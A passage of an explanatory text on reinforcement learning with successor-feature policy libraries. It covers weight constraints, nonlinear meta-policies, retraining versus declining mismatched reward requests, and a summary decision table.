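For any reward on the four state-action pairs, the user looks for the w₁ and w₂ that give the highest return while keeping all four shares non-negative. The allowed values form a triangle whose corners correspond to the policies of staying in A, moving to B and staying there, and switching at every step. One of these policies is always optimal, and the reward doesn't have to be expressed in features.

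This approach requires solving a constrained optimisation problem for each request. It also needs many dimensions to represent every behaviour exactly. For a fixed starting distribution, the number needed is the number of state-action pairs minus the number of states, which is 312 for a grid with 104 cells and four actions. A practical model uses fewer dimensions, which limits the behaviours it can express rather than the rewards.

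The meta-policy of Alegre and colleagues can also solve some nonlinear tasks, because its weights can change during the task. If the user rewards the can only after the bottle, the corridor robot could use the weights (0, 1) until the bottle is gone and (1, 0) afterwards. The meta-policy still needs training on the true reward, but this is often easier than learning individual actions, since the same weights usually work for many steps.

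A nonlinear method can't supply information that the features lack. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's method would still send the delivery robot through the quiet room, because R(φ) is the same there as in a corridor.

### Train a new policy, or decline

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the requested reward avoids the projection, but it can take hundreds of millions of transitions in environments as complex as those in the camera experiments. Starting from the library's best policy may save time, but it is safer to keep a copy of the original, because retraining quickly destroyed the humanoid's behaviour. If similar requests are likely, the new policy is worth adding to the library, with the requested reward as a new feature.

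Declining is right when the misfit would do serious harm and nobody can train a replacement safely or in time. Whoever declines should identify the part of the request the library can't express, and can offer the closest task the library can perform. The delivery robot's user might accept fast deliveries at night, when the quiet room is empty, but the user should make that choice.

| Finding | Response | What it leaves unsolved |
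|---|---|---|
| The large residuals come from wrong labels or a harmless term | Correct the labels, or give the term its own column in the regression | Anything missing from the written request |
| The user doesn't mind losing the ignored part | Run the policy | Better policies that nobody has tried |
| Another task vector earns more in test runs | Use that vector | Behaviour that no stored policy produces |
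| A flexible function of φ fits, but a weighted sum doesn't | Add a square or product as a feature, or use a nonlinear method | Information missing from φ |
| No function of φ fits, and someone can measure what is missing | Add it as a feature and train at least one new policy | Other missing quantities |
| Nobody can say what is missing, but the reward is available during training | Train a policy on the requested reward | Different requests in the future |
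| The misfit is harmful, and training is unsafe or too slow | Decline, and name the part that doesn't fit | The request itself |
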